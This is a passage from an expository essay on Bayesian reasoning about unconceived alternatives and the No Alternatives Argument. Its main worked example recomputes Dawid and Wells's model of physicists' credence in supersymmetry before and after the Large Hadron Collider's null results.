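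A common difficulty with such arguments is choosing the reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable to the present one. *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (2025) describes Stanford's argument as an induction over all domains and periods of science. A particle physicist may doubt that Victorian theories of heredity have much bearing on particle physics today. A narrower class would be more relevant but contain fewer cases, and people can disagree about how narrow it should be just as they disagree about priors.

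The record also makes the problem look worse than it is if the question is whether a theory is viable. Nobody in 1700 had thought of Einstein's theory of gravity, but Newton's theory remains viable, to a stated precision, for slow bodies in weak gravitational fields. It was replaced by an unconceived alternative but did not fail within that domain. Darwin's theory of heredity did fail within its own domain, so it still supports the pessimist.

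In *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, Mizrahi turns Stanford's reasoning against the scepticism it supports. Philosophers have often failed to think of serious objections to their favourite views, so a parallel induction would undermine belief in that scepticism too. This is awkward for someone who wants to stop believing scientific theories altogether, but it matters less to a Bayesian pessimist, who only needs the historical record to justify a u of, say, 0.05 instead of 0.01.

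Dellsén, in *Realism and the absence of rivals*, replies that how likely a theory is to have undiscovered rivals depends on social and historical factors, such as the structure of scientific communities. The quality of the search for rivals matters. Suppose the probability that a rival exists is 0.5. A fruitless search lowers that probability to 0.44 if the search had a 20 per cent chance of finding an existing rival, and to 0.09 if it had a 90 per cent chance. Scientists in a large, competitive field where finding rivals brings prestige may therefore have more reason for optimism than a handful of Victorian naturalists had.

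### The No Alternatives Argument

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove a general theorem about fruitless searches. A theory H does not predict that scientists will fail to find alternatives to it, so their failure can support H only indirectly, by suggesting that few alternatives exist. The argument uses four variables:

- T: whether H is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with past and future observations.
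- F: whether scientists have so far failed to find an alternative that meets certain theoretical constraints, fits the existing data and predicts the outcomes of a set of future experiments.
- Y: how many such alternatives there are.
- D: how difficult the problem is, given the scientists' cleverness and resources.

Theories count as one if they make the same predictions or differ only in a detail such as the value of a parameter. Otherwise, anyone could produce endless alternatives by adjusting a number.

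The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. For someone who already knows Y, learning F makes no difference to the probability of T.
2. Y and D are independent.
3. A larger number of alternatives never makes failure to find one more probable, and greater difficulty never makes it less probable.
4. A larger number of alternatives never makes T more probable.
5. For at least one pair of possible values of Y, the smaller value makes T more probable and, at some level of difficulty, makes failure to find an alternative more probable too.

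It follows that P(T|F) > P(T), so the failure to find an alternative confirms H. To prove this, write yₖ for the probability that there are k alternatives and dⱼ for the probability of difficulty level j. Let tₖ be the probability of T given k alternatives, and fₖⱼ the probability of a fruitless search given k and j. Then

P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ × sum over all i, j and k of dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

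Having fewer alternatives never lowers either probability, so the two brackets never have opposite signs. This means that no term is negative, and the fifth assumption ensures that at least one is positive. A second theorem allows infinitely many alternatives, as long as the person is not certain that there are infinitely many.

The theorem guarantees an increase in credence but not a large one. In an invented example, H has either no alternatives or nine. H is certainly adequate if there are none, and has a 0.1 probability of being adequate if there are nine. Scientists would overlook all nine with probability 0.1 if the problem is easy and 0.9 if it is hard. An optimist and a pessimist would then respond very differently to the same failed search for alternatives.

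| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Prior that there are no alternatives | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Credence in H, before and after the search | 0.55, then 0.81 | 0.15, then 0.16 |
| Credence that the problem is hard, before and after | 0.20, then 0.30 | 0.80, then 0.96 |

To a pessimist about theory building, a fruitless search for alternatives mainly shows that the problem is hard. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger accept that such a search may confirm the difficulty of the problem more than it confirms the theory. In a blog post about their paper, they concede that the no-alternatives argument may even have negligible force. *No alternative to proliferation*, a 2017 critique of Dawid's criteria, adds that cautious scientists seldom use the argument in this form and are more likely to call a theory the best of the available alternatives.

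The philosopher Tushar Menon went further and argued that the effect is significant only with implausibly tuned priors over the number of alternatives. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. The argument then depends on the field's record, so a fruitless search for alternatives strengthens optimism that must originally come from something other than the search.

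Other critics reject the assumptions themselves. The fourth and fifth assumptions connect the number of alternatives to the probability of H. In *Dawid et al.’s No Alternatives Argument*, van Basshuysen (2015) sees no reason for an empiricist to grant that connection. Scientists do not pick theories at random, so it is unclear why a theory with a million possible rivals should be less probable than one with a hundred.

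Van Basshuysen's counterexample has ten competing hypotheses with a probability of 0.1 each, the first five of which imply a common background assumption. Ruling out the first hypothesis makes that assumption less probable. He then updates again on this drop, which leaves the other four hypotheses that imply the assumption slightly below 0.1, even though they have fewer alternatives. But the second update counts the same information twice, because the drop already follows from ruling out the first hypothesis. Ordinary updating gives each of the nine remaining hypotheses a probability of 1/9. A better counterexample would use evidence that refutes the first hypothesis by casting doubt on the common assumption. Such evidence could lower the probability of the other four while reducing the number of alternatives, so counting alternatives can mislead.

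Y and D may also not be independent. Suppose half the problems in a field are easy and have one alternative solution, which scientists overlook half the time. The other half are hard and have nine alternatives, and nine times out of ten scientists overlook all of them. A fruitless search then raises the probability that there are nine alternatives from 0.5 to 0.64, so credence in H should fall. Dawid and colleagues define D as whatever affects the search apart from the number of alternatives. This makes D distinct from Y, but it does not guarantee that the two are independent in a real field.

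### Inference from past success

When scientists find no alternatives to a theory, their field's track record may help to show whether few alternatives exist or the scientists lacked the ingenuity to find them. Dawid (2017) argues in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* that a new theory gains support if similar theories in the same field have usually passed their tests, which he calls the meta-inductive argument. If many alternatives had fitted the data equally well, scientists would often have settled on the wrong one. Limited ingenuity could explain why they found no alternatives, but not why their predictions kept succeeding.

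Dawid uses the two arguments to support each other. The track record makes it more plausible that a fruitless search for alternatives reflects a real lack of them, and the fruitless search helps identify which earlier theories are comparable. His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their masses. Almost all physicists trusted the general mechanism before experiments at the Large Hadron Collider found a Higgs boson in 2012, but they left open which specific version of it was right.

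If viable theories are rare, a theory can pass a test and still probably not be viable. Suppose that one theory in 1,000 is viable, that viable theories always pass the test and that others pass 5 per cent of the time. A theory that passes then has only about a 2 per cent chance of being viable. The no-miracles argument for scientific realism is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. The philosopher Colin Howson objected that this argument fails to account for how rare viable theories might be. Dawid and Hartmann reply in *The no miracles argument without the base rate fallacy* that his objection applies to only one of two versions of the argument.

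The version they defend starts from how often theories in a field succeed. If 60 per cent of them pass the same test, about 58 per cent must be viable to produce that many successes. A theory that passes is then viable with a probability of about 0.96. The frequency of success therefore gives information about the base rate that a single success cannot. But using it requires an estimate of how often non-viable theories would pass, and people may disagree about that likelihood too.

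The reference class matters here as much as it does for Stanford. If 8 of 10 closely related theories succeeded, but only 12 of 40 in the wider field, the next theory's estimated chance of success is 0.75 based on the narrow class and 0.31 based on the wide one. These estimates use the formula (successes + 1) / (cases + 2), which assumes a flat prior over the success rate and independent cases. If the ten related theories all built on one successful framework, their successes provide less evidence about a theory that departs from it.

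People may also select the cases after the fact. Dardashti, Fischer and Harlander (2025), in *The life cycle of scientific principles*, describe how physicists came to trust naturalness, the principle that a theory should not need fine-tuning, partly because of past successes reconstructed in hindsight. Someone who collects only the cases in which a principle would have worked will overestimate its reliability. A fair track record needs a rule for choosing cases that doesn't depend on how they turned out.

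String theory, which aims to describe all the forces of nature including gravity, shows how hard it is to apply a record of past success to a new kind of theory. It is much more difficult and less well understood than the theories behind particle physics' past successes, so physicists may be worse at judging what alternatives it has. Dawid therefore adds a third argument, from unexpected explanations. If only a few theories are possible in an area with many problems, each should solve several of them, including some that its inventors did not have in mind. But a theory may also solve several problems because they share a deeper connection that has nothing to do with that theory. Dawid claims only that the three arguments together can be significant, and accepts that no such reasoning has ever conclusively confirmed a theory in any field.

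### Shimony's rule and a floor on priors

A track record can also justify a minimum prior for theories that scientists have already proposed. Dawid and Wells recommend a starting credence of 1 to 3 per cent for a theory that fits the known data and has no serious conceptual problems, even if nothing yet supports it. A credence of 2.5 per cent means expecting one in 40 theories that initially look as promising to prove viable.

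Abner Shimony, who introduced the catch-all, proposed a forerunner of this rule in the essay *Scientific Inference* (1970). Shimony let people choose their own priors but required them to give every seriously proposed hypothesis a prior high enough that the observations they envisage could lead them to prefer it. Without that condition, a person could test a hypothesis they were already bound to reject. For example, if the planned experiments can produce a Bayes factor of at most 1,000, a hypothesis with a prior of one in a million can reach a posterior of at most about 0.001. Shimony's rule would therefore exclude sceptics who can prolong a disagreement by starting from an arbitrarily low prior.

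Shimony's rule doesn't set a universal minimum prior, and people must decide which proposals are serious. A fixed minimum also can't be applied to too many proposals, since 40 mutually exclusive theories with a prior of 2.5 per cent each would leave nothing for the catch-all. Viability eases this problem somewhat, because two theories that agree on everything measurable within a domain can both be viable there, so the credences in their viability can add up to more than one.

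The rule for serious proposals cannot apply to unconceived alternatives, because nobody has proposed them. Shimony's fairly high prior for the catch-all and Dawid and Wells's minimum of about 1 per cent for an unknown explanation both rest on separate judgements about how often scientists have missed the right answer.

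## A worked model: belief in low-energy supersymmetry

Many particle physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to find supersymmetric particles, and many lost confidence in supersymmetry when it found none. Dawid and Wells give supersymmetry a low starting credence, add explicit probabilities for unconceived explanations, and calculate how confident an optimist and a pessimist about theory building could have been before and after the LHC's results. The figures come from their 2024 preprint, and the version published in *Synthese* in 2025 has the same overall conclusions.

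### Supersymmetry, unification and naturalness

The Standard Model is the established theory of the known elementary particles and of every force except gravity. Supersymmetry gives each particle a partner, or superpartner, whose spin differs by half a unit. If the symmetry were exact, the electron's partner would have the same mass as the electron, and physicists would have seen it long ago. Something must therefore break the symmetry and make the partners heavier, but the theory does not determine how much heavier.

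Low-energy supersymmetry is the hypothesis that experiments below a stated energy could establish supersymmetry. That energy is around 1 teraelectronvolt (TeV), or 1,000 GeV, for ordinary versions and around 1,000 TeV for split supersymmetry, a variant in which the partners of the force-carrying particles are much lighter than many of the other partners.

Grand unification is the idea that the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces are remnants of a single force that existed at energies of perhaps 10¹⁶ GeV. No collider will come near that energy, so the evidence for unification is indirect. A theory can include either supersymmetry or unification without the other.

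The naturalness argument concerns the Higgs boson, whose mass is about 10¹⁶ times smaller than the Planck scale. In the Standard Model, quantum effects from any very heavy particle raise the Higgs mass towards that particle's mass unless something cancels them extremely precisely. Supersymmetry provides most of this cancellation because the effects of each particle and its partner nearly offset each other. This works well only if the partners are not much heavier than the Higgs boson, so many physicists expected the LHC to find them. Partners of about 3 TeV would already require a cancellation to roughly one part in 1,000. Most physicists are somewhat uncomfortable with such fine-tuning, while a smaller group thinks it has no bearing on whether a theory is right.

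### Four core theories and six findings

Supersymmetry and unification can each hold or fail, which makes four core theories: the Standard Model alone, supersymmetry alone, unification alone, and both together. These cover every possibility, so the model needs no separate catch-all. Any other new physics, including physics nobody has thought of, counts as an addition to one of the four. "The Standard Model alone" therefore means only that the world has neither low-energy supersymmetry nor unification.

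Dawid and Wells then estimate how probable each of six findings is under each core theory.

**Matter fits unified families.** Each generation of matter particles has sixteen members, counting the quarks' three colours and a right-handed neutrino. Their charges let all sixteen fit exactly into one family of SO(10), a symmetry group on which a unified theory can be built. To see how often this would happen by accident, Dawid and Wells kept the Standard Model's particles but varied their hypercharge, a property that helps determine how particles interact, over the whole numbers from −6 to 6. They found 62 mathematically consistent sets of values, and 2 of these (about 3.2 per cent) fitted unified families. They also cite an independent estimate of about 1 per cent.

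**The forces' strengths converge.** The strengths of the three forces, called couplings, change slowly with energy, and physicists can calculate them at energies beyond the reach of experiments. With superpartners near 1 TeV, the couplings almost meet at about 10¹⁶ GeV. Without superpartners, they come closest at about 10¹⁴ GeV and miss by more, so a unified theory without supersymmetry needs uncomfortably large corrections from its own heavy particles.

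The probability of accidental convergence depends on a parameter prior. Dawid and Wells assumed a uniform prior from 0 to 10 for 1/g², where g is a coupling, and counted three couplings as unifiable if their values of 1/g² lay within 0.42 of each other. About 0.5 per cent of random draws passed. Lowering the upper limit to 3.2 raised the figure to 4.7 per cent. They grant that no choice of range is strictly defensible, and the model uses 0.1 per cent for this probability. In earlier slides, they had calculated 0.61 per cent for couplings that meet at least as well as in the Standard Model and 0.045 per cent for couplings that meet about as well as in supersymmetry.

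**The Higgs and Planck scales lie far apart.** If every energy up to the Planck scale were equally probable, a scale as low as the Higgs boson's would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. Dawid and Wells use 10⁻⁶ for theories without supersymmetry, but the difference hardly matters, because the probability of an unconceived explanation limits the argument's strength with either number. Supersymmetry makes the separation possible without strictly predicting it, so they give the separation a probability of 1/16 under supersymmetry, one part for each factor of ten between the scales. They then halve this, because they assign half the prior probability of low-energy supersymmetry to split versions, which hardly reduce the fine-tuning.

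**Nobody has seen a proton decay.** Unified theories allow protons to decay, and early versions implied a lifetime of roughly 10³⁰ years, short enough for experiments to detect decays. In 1983 the Irvine–Michigan–Brookhaven experiment reported finding none, and enthusiasm for unification waned. It returned in the early 1990s, when precise measurements at LEP, an earlier collider at CERN, showed how well the couplings meet with supersymmetry. Supersymmetry also raises the unification energy from 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁶ GeV. Because the proton's lifetime rises with the fourth power of that energy, this makes the lifetime more than a billion times longer. The absence of observed decays therefore counts heavily against unification without supersymmetry but only mildly against unification with it.

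**The Higgs boson is light.** The Standard Model allows any Higgs mass up to about 700 GeV, above which its calculations become unreliable. Unification alone lowers the limit to between 170 and 190 GeV. Supersymmetry ties the Higgs mass to other quantities and keeps it below about 150 GeV, even when some partners are very heavy. The measured mass is 125 GeV. If all masses up to 700 GeV were equally likely, the probability of a mass below 150 GeV would be 0.21, which Dawid and Wells round up to 0.3 in the Standard Model's favour.

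**The collider has found no superpartners.** It should have found them if an ordinary version of low-energy supersymmetry were true, but not if a split version were. With half the prior probability on each, the likelihood of finding none under low-energy supersymmetry is 0.5.

| Finding | Standard Model alone | Supersymmetry alone | Unification alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter fits unified families | 0.032 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
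| Couplings converge | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Scales lie far apart | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0325 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0325 |
| No proton decay | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Higgs mass below 150 GeV | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| No superpartners | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Two equations in the preprint attach a likelihood to the wrong theory. One assigns the 0.01 likelihood for unified families to unification alone, and the other assigns the 0.1 likelihood for proton decay to supersymmetry alone. The table uses the assignments that reproduce the published credences of all four imaginary physicists in the model.

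### From four theories to 128

The unified families, the converging couplings, the separation of scales and the light Higgs boson could each have an explanation that involves neither supersymmetry nor unification. The model therefore includes an optional extra explanation for each of these four findings. Each explanation makes its own finding certain and does not change the likelihoods of the others. The Standard Model explains the absence of proton decay and of superpartners well enough by itself, so those findings need no extra explanation.

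A fifth option, which concerns naturalness, is to prefer a logarithmic prior for the energy scale to a flat one, even without an explanation for the separation of scales. The observed separation then has a probability of 1/16 under any theory, and supersymmetry loses its advantage. Dawid and Wells treat this logarithmic measure as a hypothesis and count it among the unconceived alternatives, although it is an opinion about the right prior for a parameter.

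Each of the four core theories can have any combination of the five additions, which gives 4 × 2⁵ = 128 theories. Each addition multiplies a theory's prior by the addition's own probability. The credence in supersymmetry is the total posterior of the 64 theories that include it.

### Optimist, pessimist and two in between

Agent A is the optimist, agent B is neutral and agent C is the pessimist. A fourth agent, B*, agrees with B about everything except naturalness, which B* distrusts.

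| Prior credence | A | B | B* | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-energy supersymmetry | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Grand unification | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Unconceived explanation of the unified families | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Unconceived explanation of the converging couplings | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Unconceived explanation of the separation of scales | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
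| Logarithmic measure for energy scales | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Another explanation of the light Higgs boson | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A, B and B* start with a credence of 0.025 in supersymmetry, or one success in 40 comparable theories. They raise this to 0.10 for four reasons that the model doesn't calculate in detail: supersymmetry is the largest possible symmetry of its kind, it offers a natural way to bring in gravity, string theory implies it, and its lightest partner particle could be the unseen dark matter whose gravity affects how galaxies rotate. Dawid and Wells leave dark matter out of the explicit calculation because supersymmetry does not guarantee a stable lightest partner, it is hard to say how much dark matter it would produce, and other theories also offer candidates.

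C expects only a little over 1 in 100 such theories to succeed and raises this probability to 0.05 in light of the supporting arguments. This multiplies the odds by roughly four, as A's increase does. On a Bayesian reading, C therefore finds the arguments about as strong as A does and differs mainly in the prior, although Dawid and Wells describe C as less impressed by them.

A, B and B* start from the same 0.025 for unification but raise it only to 0.05, because string theory does not strictly imply unification and unification offers no dark matter candidate.

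For an unconceived explanation, B uses 0.025, the same value as for a new theory without support. A halves this value and C doubles it. The light Higgs boson is an exception, because physicists already know of other theories that would explain it. A pessimist trusts those known theories less but thinks unknown ones more probable, so Dawid and Wells assume the two effects cancel and use 0.1 for everyone.

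So A and B differ only in how probable they think the additions are. C also assigns different priors to the core theories.

### Agent A's credence by hand

The model assumes that supersymmetry and unification are independent before the evidence. For A, the prior probability of both is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. The prior is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 for supersymmetry alone, 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 for unification alone, and the remaining 0.855 for the Standard Model alone.

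Nobody has to add up 128 posteriors, because the additions separate into factors. Take a finding with likelihood L under some core theory, and an extra explanation with prior u. Without the extra explanation the finding contributes L, and with it the contribution is u × 1. The factor for that finding is therefore

L + u

The model uses L + u as the effective likelihood of a coincidence. This differs slightly from the formula e(1 − u) + u because the model does not multiply the case without the addition by 1 − u. Dividing L + u by 1 + u turns it into a proper likelihood. All four core theories share this divisor, so it cancels at the end, and a factor above 1, such as 1.0125, is not a problem.

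The separation of scales has two possible additions, a full explanation with prior u₃ and the logarithmic measure with prior u₃ₙ. Four cases contribute: neither addition, the logarithmic measure only, the full explanation only, and both. Their sum is

L + u₃ₙ/16 + u₃ + u₃ × u₃ₙ

With A's priors, the last three terms are 0.0078, 0.0125 and 0.0016, so the factor is L + 0.0219. Multiplying each column gives a weight for each core theory.

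| | Standard Model alone | Supersymmetry alone | Unification alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.855 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Matter fits unified families | 0.0445 | 0.0225 | 1.0125 | 1.0125 |
| Couplings converge | 0.0135 | 0.0135 | 0.2125 | 1.0125 |
| Scales lie far apart | 0.0219 | 0.0544 | 0.0219 | 0.0544 |
| No proton decay | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Weight, in millionths | 9.0 | 1.3 | 21.2 | 139.4 |
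| Credence before the collider | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

The weights add up to 170.8, and the two theories with supersymmetry account for 140.6 of that. A's credence in supersymmetry is therefore 140.6/170.8, or 0.82, which matches the published figure. The combination of supersymmetry and unification started with a prior of one in 200 and is now by far the most probable of the four theories.

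### Why unification carries most of the support

Adding the findings to A's calculation one at a time shows where the increase comes from.

| Findings included so far | Credence in unification | Credence in supersymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Matter fits unified families | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Couplings converge | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| No proton decay | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Scales lie far apart | 0.94 | 0.82 |

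The unified families make unification more probable than not, but slightly lower the probability of supersymmetry because its likelihood in the table is lower. The converging couplings then make A nearly certain of unification, and favour unification with supersymmetry over unification alone by almost 5 to 1. The failure to find proton decay, a consequence of unification, lowers A's credence in unification. But it also favours unification with supersymmetry over unification alone by another factor of 5, which nearly doubles A's credence in supersymmetry.

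The same evidence would not have impressed A without unification. If A learnt that the forces do not unify, only the first two columns of weights would remain, and A's credence in supersymmetry would be 1.3/10.3, or about 0.12. If A learnt that they do unify, it would be 0.87. Dawid and Wells suggest that physicists may underestimate this argument because it depends on another theory that no experiment has confirmed.

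Naturalness supports supersymmetry much less than its reputation suggests. Before any allowance for unconceived explanations or the logarithmic measure, the likelihoods for the separation of scales favour supersymmetry by 32,500 to 1. With both included, the factor is 0.0544/0.0219, or 2.5, for A, 1.7 for B, and 1.3 for B* and C. These factors are far below the cap of 1/u because supersymmetry gives the separation a probability of only about 3 per cent, whereas an unconceived explanation would make it certain.

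C's calculation has the same structure but different factors for the unification evidence. C assigns an unconceived explanation four times the probability that A does, which raises the factors for the Standard Model alone on both the unified families and the couplings. The combined factor for the Standard Model alone is 0.082 × 0.051, or 0.0042, compared with 0.0006 for A. Together with C's lower priors, these factors give C a credence of 0.65 in the Standard Model alone and 0.22 in supersymmetry.

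### Before and after the collider

To calculate the credences after the LHC, Dawid and Wells add the Higgs mass and the absence of superpartners, and they remove the separation of scales. Removing this older evidence is correct because the versions of supersymmetry that would have explained the separation are the ones the collider excluded. Split supersymmetry survives, but Dawid and Wells take it to explain the separation no better than the Standard Model does, so the separation no longer helps to decide between the two. If they had multiplied all six factors, they would have credited the surviving versions with an explanation that only the excluded ones provided, and A's credence would have been 0.79.

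For A, the Higgs mass contributes 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.4, for the Standard Model alone, 0.7 for unification alone, and 1.0 for either theory with supersymmetry. The absence of superpartners halves the weights of the two supersymmetric theories. In millionths, the four weights become 164, 12, 678 and 1,281. The two supersymmetric theories have weights of 12 and 1,281, which make up 1,293 of the total 2,135, so A's probability for supersymmetry is 0.61.

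The next table gives the four agents' credence in supersymmetry. The rows marked "before" and "after" are the published results, and the other rows follow from the same inputs.

| Findings included | A | B | B* | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Unified families, couplings, no proton decay | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| The same three and the separation of scales (before) | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
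| The same three and the Higgs mass | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| The same three, the Higgs mass and no superpartners (after) | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

A's credence falls the most, from 0.82 to 0.61, which roughly doubles A's doubt about the theory. Most of the fall comes from the collapse of the naturalness argument, which brings A back to 0.65. The new measurements then nearly cancel, since the Higgs mass raises A's credence to 0.75 and the absence of superpartners lowers it to 0.61. B*'s credence falls less because B* never gave much weight to naturalness, and after the collider results B* and B agree exactly.

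For C, the Higgs mass slightly outweighs the absence of superpartners. The failed search halves everyone's odds on supersymmetry, but the Higgs mass multiplies C's odds by 2.2 and A's by only 1.6. A's odds rise less because A regards unification alone as the main rival, and it also favours a light Higgs boson, while C's main rival is the Standard Model alone, which doesn't. C's overall credence still drops from 0.22 to 0.19, because C too loses the small contribution from naturalness.

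Three of the agents hardly change their credence in unification. A goes from 0.94 to 0.92, B from 0.83 to 0.82 and B* from 0.80 to 0.82. C's credence rises from 0.32 to 0.38, because a light Higgs boson is more probable under unification than under the Standard Model alone.

These results conflict with the view of many particle physicists that the failed searches are a severe blow. Dawid and Wells conclude that the LHC justified a moderate loss of confidence for those who had started out hopeful and very little for anyone else. They use 0.61 and 0.19 to illustrate what follows from a general attitude, not as the right credences. They consider priors much below C's hard to defend given the past successes of particle physics.

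### What the surviving credence refers to

Searches published since the preprint have still found no superpartners. *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (2026), which includes some data from the collider's third run, reports no significant excess. The third run has ended, but most public results still rest on the second. According to *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025), a review of work at another LHC detector, physicists expected the third run to deliver more than twice as much data.

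Limits on the masses reach about 2.4 TeV for the partner of the gluon, which carries the strong force, and about 1.8 TeV for the partners of the lighter quarks. Partners that do not interact through the strong force are harder to produce. *What has the LHC told us about the electroweakino sector* (Athron, Balázs and colleagues, 2026) combines 34 searches with 63 other LHC measurements to constrain the partners of the Higgs boson and of the carriers of the electromagnetic and weak forces. An earlier analysis of this kind found no general limit on the lightest of these partners, but the new one excludes some light combinations. Several searches show small excesses over the expected background, but no version of the theory that Athron and colleagues examined fits them all at once.

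The likelihood of 0.5 for the absence of superpartners assumes that these limits exclude every ordinary version and no split version. The first assumption is somewhat harsh. *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry* (2025), whose full title ends with "really?", points out that experimenters usually derive their limits from simplified models with two or three new particles, and realistic versions can escape those limits. The second assumption is generous, because split supersymmetry can include a partner of the gluon light enough for the collider to have found. Wells and others proposed the split versions between 2003 and 2005, before the LHC started, so physicists did not invent them to excuse its failed searches.

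After the collider's results, all of A's 0.61 credence in supersymmetry is in split supersymmetry, in which many of the partners could be as heavy as 1,000 TeV. Even the lightest partner, if it makes up the dark matter, would have a mass of about 1.1 or 2.3 TeV in two of the most appealing versions. Dawid and Wells judge both masses to be well beyond the LHC's reach. A physicist could therefore share A's credence in supersymmetry and still think it unlikely that the LHC will ever find a superpartner.

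## Requiring the same attitude towards all the evidence

In the slides of their talk, Dawid and Wells report that most observers think supersymmetry has lost much of its credibility, because the collider has ruled out most of the masses that low-energy versions allowed. Agent A, the optimist in their model, loses much less confidence and ends at 0.61. A physicist who started from different priors could lose more confidence than A. But Dawid and Wells argue that a very large fall usually requires judging the evidence against supersymmetry by a different standard from the evidence for it, which is harder to defend.

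### The argument step by step

1. The probabilities that a person gives to unconceived explanations in one field all express a single judgement about how often scientists in that field miss the right explanation.
2. Priors should not differ substantially without a reason.
3. So anyone who counts the loss of part of a theory's parameter space against it must also count its successful predictions in its favour.

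People may therefore hold very different credences in a theory, but the same new evidence should not change those credences in very different ways.

Dawid and Wells state the rule about unexplained differences as one of their guidelines, but they leave the single judgement implicit in the numbers they choose for their agents. For most unconceived explanations, the pessimist C doubles the neutral agent B's probability and A halves it.

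The argument that equal treatment requires counting successes assumes that the two kinds of evidence are alike. The failed search excluded half the prior probability of low-energy supersymmetry, and the Higgs mass fell within the narrower range that supersymmetry allows. In both cases, physicists treat a share of a range of possible values as a probability.

Some physicists reject that conversion unless a physical law gives the probabilities of the different values. Dawid and Wells reply that a Bayesian must assign some probability to the alternatives, or else the evidence cannot significantly confirm anything. They add that supporters who cite the Higgs mass and sceptics who cite the excluded superpartners both seem to accept the conversion already. A physicist who rejects it altogether can still be consistent, but cannot use the lost parameter space as evidence against supersymmetry.

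### What the probability axioms allow

The axioms of probability restrict how credences in logically related propositions fit together. For example, they rule out giving both a theory and its negation a probability of 0.6. But an unknown explanation of the unified families could exist without an unknown explanation of the light Higgs boson, and vice versa. A person can therefore give one a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.9 without breaking any axiom, and no bookmaker could devise a set of bets on which that person was certain to lose.

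Someone can ignore the Higgs mass in two ways. They can know the measurement but leave it out of the calculation, which violates the ordinary Bayesian rule of updating on all the evidence. They can also include the measurement but give it no weight, by being certain that something else would have made the Higgs boson light whichever core theory is true. The measurement then has a likelihood of 1 under every core theory, so the Bayes factor is 1. This follows the ordinary rule, so objecting to it takes a further requirement, such as taking the same attitude towards all the evidence.

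The axioms do imply equal probabilities if the person accepts one more assumption. Suppose that B believes particle physicists miss explanations at some unknown rate q, which is the same for every question. B's probability for each unconceived explanation must then equal the average of q over B's opinion about it. If that opinion has the density

p(q) = 39(1 − q)³⁸

the average is 1/40, or 0.025, which is the value B uses in the model.

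With a shared rate, if B learnt that one of the findings had an explanation nobody had thought of, B's estimate of the rate would rise to 2/41, or 0.049, and B would become almost as pessimistic as C about the other findings. Dawid and Wells treat the unconceived explanations as independent, so in their model the discovery would not affect the other findings. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all these probabilities express one judgement about the field. But the effect on the results is small. A shared rate roughly doubles the probability that the unified families and the converging couplings both have unconceived explanations, from 0.0006 to 0.0012, which lowers B's final credence in supersymmetry from 0.54 to 0.51.

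### How much the requirement narrows the range

The inputs of the supersymmetry model can also describe people with inconsistent attitudes. A mixed agent, for example, shares A's priors for supersymmetry and unification and A's trust in naturalness. But this agent uses C's higher probabilities for unconceived explanations of the unified families and the converging couplings. The table shows each agent's final credence in supersymmetry, depending on which of the collider's two findings they take into account. In every case, the separation of scales no longer supports the theory.

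| Findings counted | A | B | C | Mixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the collider | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Higgs mass only | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| No superpartners only | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

The two findings nearly cancel, but counting only the missing superpartners lowers A's credence to 0.48 and C's to 0.10. The mixed agent's credence then falls from 0.65, which makes supersymmetry more likely than not, to 0.27, which is odds of nearly 3 to 1 against it. Many physicists describe a similar change of mind. If the mixed agent also counts the Higgs mass, its credence falls only to 0.43.

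A short formula shows where the limit on these changes comes from:

odds after the collider / odds before = H / (2N)

Here N is the factor by which naturalness used to favour supersymmetry, the 2 comes from the failed search, and H is the Bayes factor from the Higgs mass. N is 2.5 for A and 1.3 for C. H ranges from 1.4 (1/0.7) for someone who sees unification alone as the only serious rival to supersymmetry, to 2.5 (1/0.4) for someone who sees the Standard Model alone as the only serious rival.

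Anyone whose opinion of naturalness lies between A's and C's must therefore multiply their odds on supersymmetry by between 0.29 and 0.96. These limits hold for any starting credence in supersymmetry and opinion about unification. If people could choose any probability from 0 to 1 for another explanation of the light Higgs boson, the limits would be 0.20 and 1.15.

So the requirement does narrow the range. How much a person's odds change depends on whether they give the Higgs mass proper weight. Being optimistic about some questions and pessimistic about others does not by itself produce a large change. When both findings count, the mixed agent's odds fall to 0.41 times their former value, a smaller fall than A's, to 0.33. Mixed attitudes have more effect on the level of credence, since the mixed agent ends at 0.43 and A at 0.61 despite having the same priors for the core theories.

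"Tightly limited" is also relative. The odds can still fall by more than two thirds or hardly at all. But people disagree more about how high the odds are than about how far they fall, since A's odds are 16 times C's before the collider and 6 times C's afterwards.
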